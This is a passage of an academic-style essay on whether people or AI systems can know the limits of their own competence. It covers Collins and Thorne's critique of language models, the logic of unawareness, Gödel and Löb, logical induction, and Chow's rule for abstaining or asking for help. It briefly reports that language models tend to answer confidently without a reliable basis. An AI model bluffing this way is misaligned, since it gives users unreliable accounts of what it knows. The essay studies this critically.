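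Henry's eyesight and the barn are the same in every row, but he is hopeless in his county, reliable in his state and poor in his country. Brandom infers that the facts about Henry and his surroundings don't settle whether he is reliable until somebody chooses which range of cases to count. In Brandom's view, calling Henry reliable means being willing to rely on him, by treating his "That's a barn" as a good reason to believe a barn is there, and other people can make that assessment without him. Brandom also imagines an archaeologist who can tell Toltec from Aztec potsherds at a glance but distrusts her first impressions and always checks them in the laboratory. Her colleagues have noticed how often those impressions turn out right, so they know more about where her competence lies than she does.

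The same problem arises for a program that reads chest X-rays. Suppose it is right about 96% of all X-rays, 80% of children's X-rays, and 93% of children's X-rays from one machine. An X-ray of a child from that machine belongs to all three groups. Whether it falls inside the program's competence boundary depends on the choice of group and the accuracy required, so nobody could find the boundary just by inspecting the program.

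A program's share of right answers can depend on the range of cases without depending on other people. A stone's speed is also relative, since somebody has to choose a frame of reference before stating it, but the stone would move with nobody there. Once the range is fixed, the share of right answers is an ordinary fact, which a program could calculate from a record of its results. Often the circumstances largely settle the range too. If the hospital will send the program only children's X-rays next month, its record on children's X-rays matters to anyone who wants to avoid errors that month. The program could tell from the incoming images that they are children's.

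A standard can also be independent of a person's inclinations without coming from other people. Suppose a woman who has lived alone on an island since infancy mistakes a speckled mushroom for a safe kind and is ill for two days. She was inclined to think it safe and was wrong, though nobody was there to correct her. After a few such illnesses she avoids all speckled mushrooms, which looks very much like knowing a limit. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, who rejected Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, held that following a rule takes a regular practice but not necessarily a shared one. Kripke's answer to cases like the islander's was that if we describe a castaway as following rules, we take him into our community and apply our criteria to him. Perhaps we do, but then only the people describing him need a community, and we could take a machine into ours in the same way.

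The island example works because poison clearly shows whether a judgement was right. Some limits have no such check. Whether a pressure of 88 is worth waking the consultant for depends partly on what consultants in that hospital expect, and without those expectations the doctor couldn't be right or wrong about it. This standard is social, but that doesn't mean only members of the group can meet it, because an outsider can learn what the consultants want.

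Brandom would not accept this, because he holds that nothing has concepts unless it takes part in a practice of making claims and holding others to theirs. On his account, a program that only tracked the consultants' expectations would have made no claim that could be right or wrong. This is the constitutive social claim in its strongest form, but it depends on Brandom's whole theory of meaning. The barn case alone shows only that someone has to choose a range.

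### Collins on learning from a community

Harry Collins, the sociologist who criticised the rule-based programs, argues that people acquire expertise only by socialisation into a group that has it, because much of what experts know is tacit, meaning that they can't or don't put it into words. He bases this argument on 45 years of fieldwork among physicists who study gravitational waves, and he reports passing two tests in which he had to answer questions about the field as a physicist would.

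Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, illustrate this with an early type of gas laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the top electrode. That made one wire short, which turned out to be essential. They didn't need to know why at first, and the explanation was published only later. This is an example of unawareness, because a builder with only the diagram could see that the laser had failed, but nothing in the diagram suggested that the length of a wire might matter.

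Their other main example comes from a 2014 study by Collins. He sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. One called it professionally done, but they recognised it as fringe science and decided not to follow it up, for reasons such as its style, an unfamiliar journal and an author with little record of achievement. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists pick up these criteria mostly from conversation in small, closed groups, which language models can't join. A model might arrive at similar criteria from the statistics of published text, but Collins and Thorne think physicists would distrust this approach, because a purely statistical filter would also reject every radical new idea.

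This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the laser. Several of the physicists' reasons, including the author's achievements and the journal's rate of self-citation, seem checkable in written records. Collins and Thorne reply that someone still has to judge how much self-citation is too much, which is Kant's point again. But a network trained on many examples might learn to make that judgement too, without anyone stating a threshold.

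Collins divides human socialisation into three stages. A child learns to speak and acquires moral concepts at home, learns written language and early technical ideas at school, and then learns a specialism at university or in an apprenticeship. Collins says a language model begins most of the way through the school stage, since it starts with text. He speculates that the home stage, which the model misses, is where children learn what truth is, because the people around them call the same thing by the same name every time, whereas the internet offers every opinion at once. To argue that consciousness isn't the issue, he imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and whose only introduction to the world is the entire internet. He thinks this child wouldn't form a stable picture of the world either.

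On this account, missing the early stages should also affect whether a model recognises its own limits. Collins and Thorne say that people assess their own expertise before making a claim and that language models don't. *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (2026), which they wrote with two colleagues, lists "failures of reflexivity" as one of three classes of error. According to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), the proposed cause is that models lack the "classroom sensibility" people acquire from an early age, which teaches them when evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty. Models have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis.

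Training a model partly counts as socialisation, if socialisation means acquiring knowledge and standards among people who correct, teach and hold one to account. The people whose writing a model learns from weren't addressing it. Human raters do correct it, and Collins calls their feedback "retrospective socialisation", comparing the developers to surrogate parents who add a moral compass afterwards. But the raters and the model don't share a life or a job, and the model has no standing among them that it could lose by bluffing. A trainee on a hospital ward does have standing to lose, because if she invents a blood result, her colleagues may not trust the next one she reports.

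These differences are real, but they may not cause the response imperative. The raters' preference for confident answers could produce it on its own, which would be a bad kind of socialisation. Schools can encourage the same habit when an exam gives marks for a lucky guess and none for a blank. In both cases the remedy is to change what is rewarded, which doesn't require giving the model a human upbringing. Collins could reply that rewarding a model for admitting doubt only teaches it to do so in the kinds of case the trainers thought of, but experiments can test how well the training carries over to new cases.

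Collins and Thorne also argue that models seem to get cleverer because human writing has improved. In 2023, ChatGPT failed on an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. About a year later, models solved it. Collins and Thorne attribute this to changes in what people had written or to corrections by hand, not to better reasoning. So they invented a new version, and a panel of models answered it very differently from a panel of people. They predict that models will soon solve this one too, by the same means. This makes their view hard to refute, because they can treat any failure as a lack of understanding and any success as understanding borrowed from people. A better test would compare newer and older models on puzzles that nobody has written about yet. Their explanation also fits poorly with the automatic checking of mathematical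 answers during training, because that correction doesn't come from anyone's writing.

They make a stronger point about what they call overshadowing. When one answer dominates the written record, a model may give that answer even after a small change to the question has made the answer nonsensical. Such a model fails to detect that a familiar solution no longer applies, and it will be most confident when it should re-examine the question.

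*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups these models with writing, print, markets and state bureaucracies, as systems that let people use and reorganise information that other people have created. On that view, asking whether a model has been socialised is a bit like asking whether a library has. The knowledge in a library comes from social life, but the library is not a member of any community of readers. That would help explain why the expressions of doubt a model learns from human writing may not match the gaps in its own knowledge.

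Collins allows that machines could become insiders. He says that future ones might be brought up in something like a family, once they understand speech and recognise objects well enough. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a language model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their talk, as Collins did. They think the model would still lack the general apprenticeship in physics that comes first, but they add that Collins lacks it too. Elsewhere, Collins acknowledges his own limits, writing that he wouldn't have a hope of passing as an expert on artificial intelligence, a field in which he has never been an insider.

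### Haugeland and Smith on caring

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". In his view, understanding what someone says, or what is going on in a room, depends on things mattering to you, and nothing matters to a computer. He later argued that even treating something as a chess piece or a physical particle involves a commitment. For example, a scientist whose instruments show something her theory rules out can't just record the result. She has to recheck the measurement or repair the theory, and may eventually have to give the theory up.

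Brian Cantwell Smith developed this idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what present computers do "reckoning" and grants that they do it extremely well. Judgement, in his sense, is deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and fits the situation. A system with judgement would hold its representations accountable to the world they represent. Suppose a porter files a clear X-ray of a healthy lung under the wrong patient's name. A program that finds the lung healthy has done its job. A doctor who cares about the patient uses the image only to find out about him, so she might notice that he can hardly breathe and ask whose X-ray it is.

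Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, tries to make this kind of commitment testable. He agrees that a commitment is more than a disposition. Someone committed to a norm can break it, but she must be ready to criticise herself or accept criticism, and to try to do better. He doubts that researchers will soon be able to detect such attitudes by looking for beliefs inside a network, so he proposes a behavioural test. It involves a goal set by the experimenter, an environment, the system's strategy, and its constraints, meaning any facts about the system that limit its performance. The experimenter changes a constraint and observes whether the system switches to the best strategy still available to it. If it does, it has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity towards that goal, which he argues is necessary and sufficient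 for being committed to it.

Commitments in this sense come in degrees. One vegan eats meat when she is very hungry, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. One system is more committed than another if everything that would make the first abandon a commitment would also make the second abandon it, but not the reverse. Fleig-Goldstein concludes that language models already have real but limited commitments. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, OpenAI's GPT-3 might apologise and agree, while GPT-4 kept to the correct answer. By contrast, he describes image generators that draw an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologise, and draw another elephant.

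The arithmetic example should also check that GPT-4 backs down when the user is right, because a system that never gives way would pass the current version. The method can easily be adapted to test whether a system knows its limits. For example, the X-ray program might have the goal of answering only when it is likely to be right, and normally refer 5 cases in 100 to a radiologist. If engineers blur its images and it makes many more mistakes but still refers only 5 in 100, it has not kept to that goal. If it refers 30, and returns to 5 when the images are sharp again, it has adjusted in both directions, as the test requires.

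Smith would probably call this very good reckoning. Fleig-Goldstein's account awkwardly implies that a chess program is committed to winning if it always makes the best use of whatever time it gets, though few people would say it cares about winning. He can answer that he is offering a test for commitment, not a definition of it. The disagreement is then about whether caring adds anything the test would miss.

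Caring probably does add something. The engineers could test for blurred images because they had thought of them, but nobody thought of the porter. A person who cares keeps looking for ways of being wrong that aren't on any list. But people can have other reasons to look. A surgeon who checks everything twice because she is terrified of being sued may know her limits better than a devoted colleague who is too trusting. For this part of judgement, the checking seems to matter more than the motive.

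Johnson and colleagues propose to build that kind of checking into machines. They describe wisdom as having both strategies for a problem and metacognitive strategies for managing them, by finding missing information, choosing when two strategies conflict, and rejecting absurd results. In their example, a cardiologist notices that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms (intellectual humility), asks a junior colleague (perspective seeking), considers whether his experience fits this unusual patient (context adaptability), and adopts his view (epistemic deference). Some of these parts have simple counterparts in existing programs. For example, asking a language model "could you be wrong?" leads it to bring up possible errors and biases that it had left out, even if no one has prepared a list of errors in advance.

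Deciding when to be humble also takes judgement, but this needn't restart Kant's regress if training can shape the higher strategies as it shapes the lower ones. Concern for others is harder to supply. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that most theories of wisdom include it and that metacognition doesn't cover it. They suggest that even a selfish agent may do best by serving the common good when it deals with the same partners repeatedly or has a reputation to protect. Neither condition would hold for a program that interacts with each user once and keeps no record.

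Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), two of them from that group, have since added a social element in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*. They define machine metacognition by what it does and don't require consciousness. But they argue that a program's signal of doubt becomes meaningful and accountable only through its setting, which includes the interface that displays the signal, the routine that acts on it and the people who answer for the result. The same warning might lead one doctor to re-examine a patient, while another doctor ignores it. This is a claim about when a warning matters in practice, and a program could still be right about its own limits even if everyone ignored it.

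### Developmental or constitutive?

Kant's regress supports neither social claim. He treated judgement as a natural talent that practice sharpens, and practice can be solitary.

Collins's argument supports only the developmental claim. It concerns how people acquire expertise, and he allows that a machine with the right upbringing might acquire it too. He judges whether someone has been socialised by whether they can pass for a member of the group in conversation. If something passed without an upbringing, that would be evidence against him, and his theory gives him no good reason to deny that it had the expertise.

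The argument from rule-following would establish the constitutive claim if the community reading of Wittgenstein were right and applied to the knower as well as to the standard. Brandom's theory of meaning would extend it to the knower. Without that theory, the barn case and the pupil support a weaker claim, that people often have to decide what counts as a mistake and which cases to count. A system that accepted other people's decisions on both could then know its limits without belonging to the group.

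Haugeland and Smith think caring is part of what judgement is, which is a constitutive claim but not a social one. The woman on the island cares very much whether the mushroom is safe. The claim would become social if caring whether one is right had to include answering to other people. The definition of commitment that Fleig-Goldstein borrows from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami doesn't require this, because a person can meet it by being self-critical *or* by accepting criticism from another.

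## What logic can and cannot say about one's own ignorance

If the formal claim is true, a procedure must be able to conclude "I don't know that". Logicians and economists express such conclusions in a standard model. They list all the ways things might be, called states, and write Ω for the set of all states. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which a patient has a collapsed lung. For each state, the model specifies which states a person considers possible when that one is actual. She knows an event if it holds in every state she considers possible, and K(E) is the set of states in which she knows the event E.

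Suppose the junior doctor sees a faint line on an X-ray, and there are only two states, a collapsed lung and a fold of skin. She considers both possible whichever is actual, so in neither state does she know that the lung has collapsed. Since this holds in every state she considers possible, she knows that she doesn't know. A short program could do the same calculation about itself.

Economists usually assume negative introspection, the axiom that whoever doesn't know something knows that they don't know it. In symbols this is ¬K(E) ⊆ K¬K(E), where ¬ means "not" and ⊆ means "is contained in". Real people don't always satisfy this axiom. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) describes someone who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations will rule out the driveway he wants. He doesn't know about the regulations, but it would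 be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't know about them.

### Concluding that one does not know

In *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic*, Moore (1983) modelled how an ideally rational agent reasons about its own beliefs, and called the result autoepistemic logic. In his best-known example, I would know if I had an older brother, I don't know of one, so I have none. If B stands for "I have an older brother" and L for "I believe that", the premises are B → LB and ¬LB, and the conclusion is ¬B. Nobody has told me that I have no older brother; I infer it from not believing that I have one. I would have to withdraw the conclusion if I learned that I had one, whereas in ordinary deduction a new premise never invalidates a proof.

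The inference is only as reliable as the premise "I would know", which is a claim about one's own competence. Most people can rely on it here because parents seldom keep a brother secret. A doctor might similarly reason that if her patient were allergic to penicillin, the hospital's records would mention it. That assumption is fairly safe for a patient who has used the hospital for thirty years, but not for a tourist who arrives unconscious. The logic doesn't settle which situation the doctor is in.

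John McCarthy's draft *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004) gives formulas for both situations. In one, a machine knows that if its battery is low, it will be aware of it, so it can infer from the lack of a warning that the battery is fine, just as Moore's agent infers that it has no brother. In the other, the machine knows that it might not be aware of a low battery, perhaps because a sensor is broken. It can't make the same inference, so it has a reason to ask someone to check.

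Moore's agent has already drawn every consequence of its beliefs, but a real reasoner that finds no brother in its memory may not have finished looking. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* therefore treats the passing of time as part of reasoning and describes a program that solves the brother problem in real time. Even an ideal agent's starting beliefs may not determine what it ends up not believing. Suppose it accepts that Ann is on call unless it believes Ben is, and that Ben is on call unless it believes Ann is. It can consistently believe that Ann is on call and not believe that Ben is, or the reverse.

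McCarthy's *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995) argues that a robot will often have to conclude that it can't answer a question from its memory and must look elsewhere. *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), his review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose, uses a telephone number to explain why this is difficult. A program that has someone's number can establish this by ordinary deduction. To prove that it can't work the number out, it has to prove that the number doesn't follow from its stored sentences. Since anything follows from contradictory sentences, such a proof would also show that the stored sentences are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

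McCarthy gets around this by having the program prove a weaker claim, that if its memory is consistent, the phone number doesn't follow from it. Suppose the program has stored a man's name and job but nothing that bears on his number. It could add any seven digits as his number without creating a contradiction, so its memory doesn't determine which digits are right. This conditional conclusion is all the program needs to consult a phone book.

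In *Knowledge Acquisition by an Intelligent Acting Agent*, Kandefer and Shapiro describe a program they built that solves a version of this problem. When a user tells it to call Mike, whose number it has, it dials. It has no number for Stu, but it believes he is a professor and has a rule that the campus database lists professors, so it searches there. Albert is neither a professor nor a student, so it tries the phone book, finds nothing and asks the user. The program treats a failed search for a number as not knowing it, without proving that the number doesn't follow from its beliefs. This is reasonable when the rules are as few and simple as these. The program can detect a gap in its knowledge and ask someone else for help without having had any upbringing, but only after its designers had told it that people have telephone numbers and where to look for them.

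### Why unawareness is harder to represent

The man with the driveway had a different problem, because he had never thought of the regulations. Dropping negative introspection isn't enough to allow for this, as Dekel and colleagues show with a Sherlock Holmes story. In it, a dog barks if a human intruder comes, a cat howls if a strange dog comes, and both are silent if nobody comes. Watson understands a bark or a howl but learns nothing from silence, so on a quiet night he still considers all three cases possible. He doesn't know whether a human intruder came, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. But if the model counts him as unaware of a human intruder because he lacks knowledge at every level of this kind, it also makes him aware of that unawareness.

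They then asked whether any model of this general kind could do better. Let U(E) be the set of states in which someone is unaware of E. The theorem uses four conditions, where ∩ means "and" and ∅ means "in no state".

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) | Someone unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it |
| KU introspection | KU(E) = ∅ | Nobody ever knows that she is unaware of E in particular |
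| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ UU(E) | Someone unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it |
| Necessitation | K(Ω) = Ω | Everybody always knows whatever is true in every state |

If a model meets all four conditions, nobody in it is ever unaware of anything. Schipper (2014), in a survey called *Unawareness*, sets out the proof in one line:

U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Suppose a doctor in 1948 is unaware of AIDS. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of being unaware of it. By plausibility, she then doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of AIDS. But by KU introspection, she can never know that she is unaware of AIDS, so "she doesn't know that she is unaware of AIDS" is true in every state and is therefore a tautology in the model. Necessitation requires her to know every tautology, and she doesn't know this one, so the model can't contain such a doctor.

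Giving up necessitation alone doesn't help much. These models usually also assume monotonicity, which means that whoever knows something knows everything it implies. If monotonicity replaces necessitation in the theorem, anyone who is unaware of one thing knows nothing at all. Dekel and colleagues found a model that drops both assumptions and allows real unawareness. But in that model, someone can be aware of a statement and still not know that the statement implies itself. When they ruled that out, anyone unaware of one thing was unaware of everything.

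They trace the problem to two features of the models. First, each state serves as both the economist's description of the world and the person's own, so her description includes distinctions she has never thought of. Second, the models define a statement as the set of states in which it is true. "AIDS exists or it doesn't" and "It is raining or it isn't" are both true in every state, so in these models the doctor can't know one without knowing the other.

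Economists came to accept the theorem as final, but the philosophers Fritz and Lederman (2016) object in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* that it assumes its conditions hold in every state. Some states are in a model only to describe what somebody considers possible. For example, an economist who models rational traders who think each other irrational needs states in which the traders are irrational, even though she doesn't predict that they ever will be. If the conditions are required to hold only in states that represent real situations, the proof fails, and Fritz and Lederman give a three-state model in which someone is unaware of something.

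Fritz and Lederman also prove a new impossibility result that avoids their own objection. It assumes that anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of both parts. In a standard model, "AIDS exists" is the same event as "AIDS exists, and it is raining or it isn't", so a person aware of the first is aware of a tautology. She is then also aware of the tautology's negation, which is a contradiction. Because a contradiction joined to any other statement is still the same event, she is aware of everything. "Aware" can mean attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, or being able to process it, and Fritz and Lederman think the assumption about "and" fails for two of these three meanings. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) also proposes a way to keep unawareness within the standard model. The claim that standard models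 "preclude" unawareness therefore looks too strong, although they are still awkward tools for representing it.

The help someone needs depends on whether they lack a concept or have it but aren't attending to it. A tired doctor who knows about collapsed lungs but isn't thinking of them needs only a reminder, which a checklist can provide. A reminder would not have helped the doctor in 1948, who lacked a concept that nobody yet had.

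The theorem restricts how a certain kind of model can describe unawareness, whether in a person or a program, so it doesn't count against machines in particular. KU introspection does describe a real limit, though. Nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular thing, because having it in mind would make them aware of it.

### Modelling what someone has not conceived of

Ten years before the theorem appeared, the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published a model that avoids it. Schipper illustrates the model with a firm worth $100 a share. The owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce the value by $20, and a potential buyer knows that an innovation might raise it by $20. Neither has ever thought of the possibility the other is considering.

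Fagin and Halpern give each person an awareness set, which is a list of the sentences that person is aware of. Someone explicitly knows a sentence if it holds in every state they consider possible and is on their list. The owner's list contains no sentence about the innovation, so he doesn't explicitly know even that the innovation will either happen or not. He can therefore know one sentence but not another that is true in the same states, which the theorem's models don't allow. The drawback is that he still "implicitly" knows sentences he has never thought of. Schipper compares this to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is unfortunately not aware of it. He admits that the comparison is a little unfair, because Fagin and Halpern also wanted to model people who fail to see all the consequences of what they know.

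Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) proposed a different repair in *Interactive Unawareness*, with several sets of states arranged in layers. In the firm example, the top layer describes both the lawsuit and the innovation. Below it, one layer describes only the lawsuit and another describes only the innovation. The bottom layer describes neither. All the states the owner considers possible are in the lawsuit-only layer. Statements about the innovation are neither true nor false there because they can't be expressed in those states, so the owner isn't failing to know a tautology.

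In this model, the owner knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, and the buyer knows that the owner is unaware of the innovation. Neither can know this about himself. This gives people a reason to consult others, whatever their upbringing, because someone else can notice a specific gap that they can't. As soon as the owner mentions the lawsuit, the buyer becomes aware of it. But this doesn't support the constitutive social claim, because whatever fills the gap only has to supply the missing idea. A second program or a newspaper report of the lawsuit could do that for the buyer.

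A person can still know that she is missing *something*. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, Halpern and Rêgo extend Fagin and Halpern's logic to express this without naming the missing thing. If X stands for explicit knowledge and A for awareness, X(∃x ¬Ax) means "I explicitly know that there is some x of which I am unaware". *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009) explains that x stands for a sentence rather than a set of states, because awareness depends on how a thing is expressed. With this extra expressive power, no procedure can determine for every formula whether it is valid, meaning true in all the logic's models, although a procedure can eventually list every valid formula.

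The logic leaves open how someone would come to know this about herself, but experience is one obvious way. Suppose a doctor finds that 6 of her last 200 difficult cases had causes she had never considered. She can expect roughly 3 in the next 100. She can't tell which patients they will be, but she has reason to take general precautions, such as keeping patients under observation for longer or asking a colleague what else it could be. A program could keep the same tally.

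### Gödel, Löb and Rice

In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved another limit on what a system can prove about itself. He showed that a consistent system of the kind Gödel studied can prove "if this system can prove the statement, then the statement is true" only for statements it can prove anyway. For example, nobody knows whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. If such a system could prove "if this system can prove that there are infinitely many, then there are", it could also prove that there are infinitely many. So the system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

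Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem implies that no program can correctly determine, for every program including itself, whether that program will ever give a wrong answer.

These results rule out complete certification, but much can still be certified. Rice's theorem is about all programs at once, and a particular program may be easy to check. For example, the code of a program that answers "I don't know" to everything shows that it never gives a wrong answer. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that is allowed to answer "can't tell" about some programs. Such a checker can be right whenever it gives a definite answer, so abstention is useful here too. And a program that reads X-rays of a fixed size and always finishes has only finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could test it on all of them. The obstacles are the astronomical number of images and the lack of a correct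 answer for each one.

Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a program from making useful estimates of its own accuracy, because those estimates don't require a proof of consistency. If radiologists check 1,000 randomly chosen readings by a program and find 960 correct, its accuracy on similar scans is probably between about 95% and 97%. The program could calculate this range itself.

### Logical induction

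A reasoner that estimates its own beliefs has to refer to itself, unlike a system that estimates its accuracy on X-rays. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows that such estimates can still be accurate. The paper describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language, including sentences about its own probabilities, and revises those probabilities over time.

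Their shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), explains the idea using a market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Very roughly, a reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a finite amount.

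Such a reasoner would come to know its own beliefs because traders could exploit its mistakes about them. Suppose it prices some share at 70 cents every day, but charges only 10 cents for a share in "today's price of that share is above 60 cents". A trader could buy the second share every day and make 90 cents each time. The profit would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making this mistake. It also learns to give well-calibrated probabilities to things it can't work out in time. For example, when it can't yet calculate a distant digit of pi, it should come to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10%.

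A logical inductor avoids contradiction about its own beliefs because it knows them very accurately but not perfectly. The contradiction could come from a sentence such as "Today's price of this sentence's share is below 50 cents." If the price were 30 cents, the sentence would be true and the share would be underpriced. If the price were 70 cents, the sentence would be false and the share would be worthless. The inductor's price approaches 50 cents, and the inductor stays unsure which side of 50 the exact price is on.

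Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones. Löb's theorem prevents a system from proving that its reasoning is trustworthy in general, but it doesn't rule out this probabilistic trust. In practice, such trust would mean delaying a decision until the system has had more time to think, much like deferring to a better-informed colleague.

This is good evidence for the formal claim because it is a mathematical proof rather than a test on one set of scans, and because the steady proving of theorems, not other people, corrects the reasoner. But it has serious limitations. Many of the guarantees hold only in the long run, which could be very long, and the algorithm is much too slow to be useful in practice. It also deals with logical questions, whereas a hospital has no procedure that keeps producing the truth about its patients, so a reasoner there might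 never discover some of its mistakes.

### Do people escape these limits?

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose argued that artificial minds are impossible without new physics, partly because he thought people escape the limits that Gödel's theorem places on formal systems. Whatever formal system of arithmetic a robot uses, a person can construct a sentence that the system can't prove but that is true if the system is sound, so the person can apparently see a truth that the robot can't.

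McCarthy replied that a program can construct this sentence too, so the robot can use it to move to a stronger system. Both the person and the robot can then construct a new sentence for the stronger system. How far each can continue is a highly technical question, and McCarthy found it implausible that human thought outside that branch of mathematics depends much on the answer. He also thought that Penrose allowed himself kinds of reasoning that he implicitly denied to machines, including reasoning about theories in general and drawing conclusions that later evidence might overturn.

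Penrose's argument also requires people to know that the system is sound. Otherwise they know only that *if* it is sound, the sentence is true, and the robot can prove that as well. People can be badly wrong about soundness. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical system as a foundation for arithmetic, and he learned that it contained a contradiction only when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902, with the second volume of his work already at the printer. But outside help can't fully certify a system either. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but he used a principle that this arithmetic can't prove, so a doubter can still question that principle.

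Some limits on self-prediction can be explained without mathematics. If you ask a friend to answer yes or no to the question "Will you answer no to this question?", either answer will be wrong, although a bystander who knows her well might correctly predict what she will say. Both she and a program asked the same question would do best to decline to answer.

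## Mathematical rules for abstaining and asking for help

Declining was right for that friend because either answer would have been wrong. More often one answer is right, and whether to answer depends on how likely the chosen answer is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. The engineer C. K. Chow, who had earlier worked on machines that recognise printed characters, published the basic rule for this in 1970. If such a machine misreads a smudged 7 on a cheque as a 1, somebody receives the wrong amount. If it rejects the 7 instead, a clerk spends a few seconds looking at it.

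Chow's rule assigns no penalty to a right answer, a penalty of 1 to an error and a penalty of c to a rejection. A machine that is right with probability p has an average penalty of 1 − p if it answers, so it should reject whenever p is below 1 − c. If the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the machine should answer only when p is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine only needs to determine whether p is above this threshold, not its exact value. It should answer whether p is 88% or 96%.

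### The price of asking

When a junior doctor calls the consultant, the consultant may also be wrong, and the call takes up his time. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and help costs k points. The system is right with probability p and the helper with probability h. On average, the system earns:

answering alone: p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L

asking: h − (1 − h)L − k = h(1 + L) − L − k

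Asking therefore pays when

p < h − k/(1 + L)

A right answer scores 1 + L points more than a wrong one, so asking for help is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than k/(1 + L). Suppose a wrong answer loses 4 points (L), asking deducts half a point (k), and the helper is right 95% of the time. Then k/(1 + L) is 0.1, and the system should ask whenever its own chance of being right is below 0.85. The other rows of the table change one value at a time.

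| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Helper's accuracy (h) | Cost of help (k) | Ask when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.55 |

A more serious mistake justifies asking more often, but the threshold never rises above h, because it makes no sense to pass a case to someone who is more likely to get it wrong. The formula therefore can't represent limits of authority. Under it, a doctor would never leave a decision to a patient who is more likely than she is to make a mistake, whatever the value of L.

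The formula also assumes that somebody has to answer. If leaving a case unanswered earns 0 points, asking is worthwhile only if it earns more than 0 on average. With the values in the first row, asking earns 0.25 points on average. If the penalty for asking were 1 point, asking would lose 0.25 points on average, and an unsure system should abstain instead.

A system also needs reliable probabilities to apply a fixed threshold. The three hypothetical programs introduced earlier to explain calibration and discrimination each read 70 of 100 scans correctly. Suppose the costs and the helper are those in the first row, and each program asks for help whenever its stated confidence is below 85%.

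| Program | Stated confidence | Scans passed to the helper | Average total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every scan | 100 | 25 |
| B | 90% on 60 scans, 40% on the rest | 40 | 40 |
| C | 99% when right, 95% when wrong | 0 | −50 |
| C, if a user reads 95% as "wrong" | as above | 30 | 77.5 |

Program C has perfect discrimination but does worst because it never reports a confidence below the threshold. Once somebody corrects its scale, it does best. Real systems often have a similar problem. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Chow's rule assumes complete knowledge of the probabilities, which engineers usually don't have, and later researchers found that it performs poorly when the estimates are badly wrong.

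The formula doesn't supply L, h or k. A program could estimate h from a record of the helper's past answers, much as it could estimate its own accuracy. But no record of scans shows how bad it is to miss a collapsed lung compared with waking a consultant for nothing. In Weizenbaum's terms, a program can decide with the formula, but somebody has to choose L and k. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) warns that designing a cost function for every classification problem may not be feasible. Even one problem may need several figures. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection varies from case to case, as it would for a doctor who can easily ask a question at noon but not at three in the morning.

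Junior doctors learn these values largely from the people around them, and they can learn the wrong ones. Suppose the true penalty for a call is 0.5 points, but fear of criticism makes it feel like 2. The doctor's threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.55, so she handles a case alone when she is only 60% sure, even if she knows exactly how likely she is to be wrong. Language models also trade off these quantities badly. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that an external rule of this kind earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own decisions about when to ask.

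### Learning what the helper is good at

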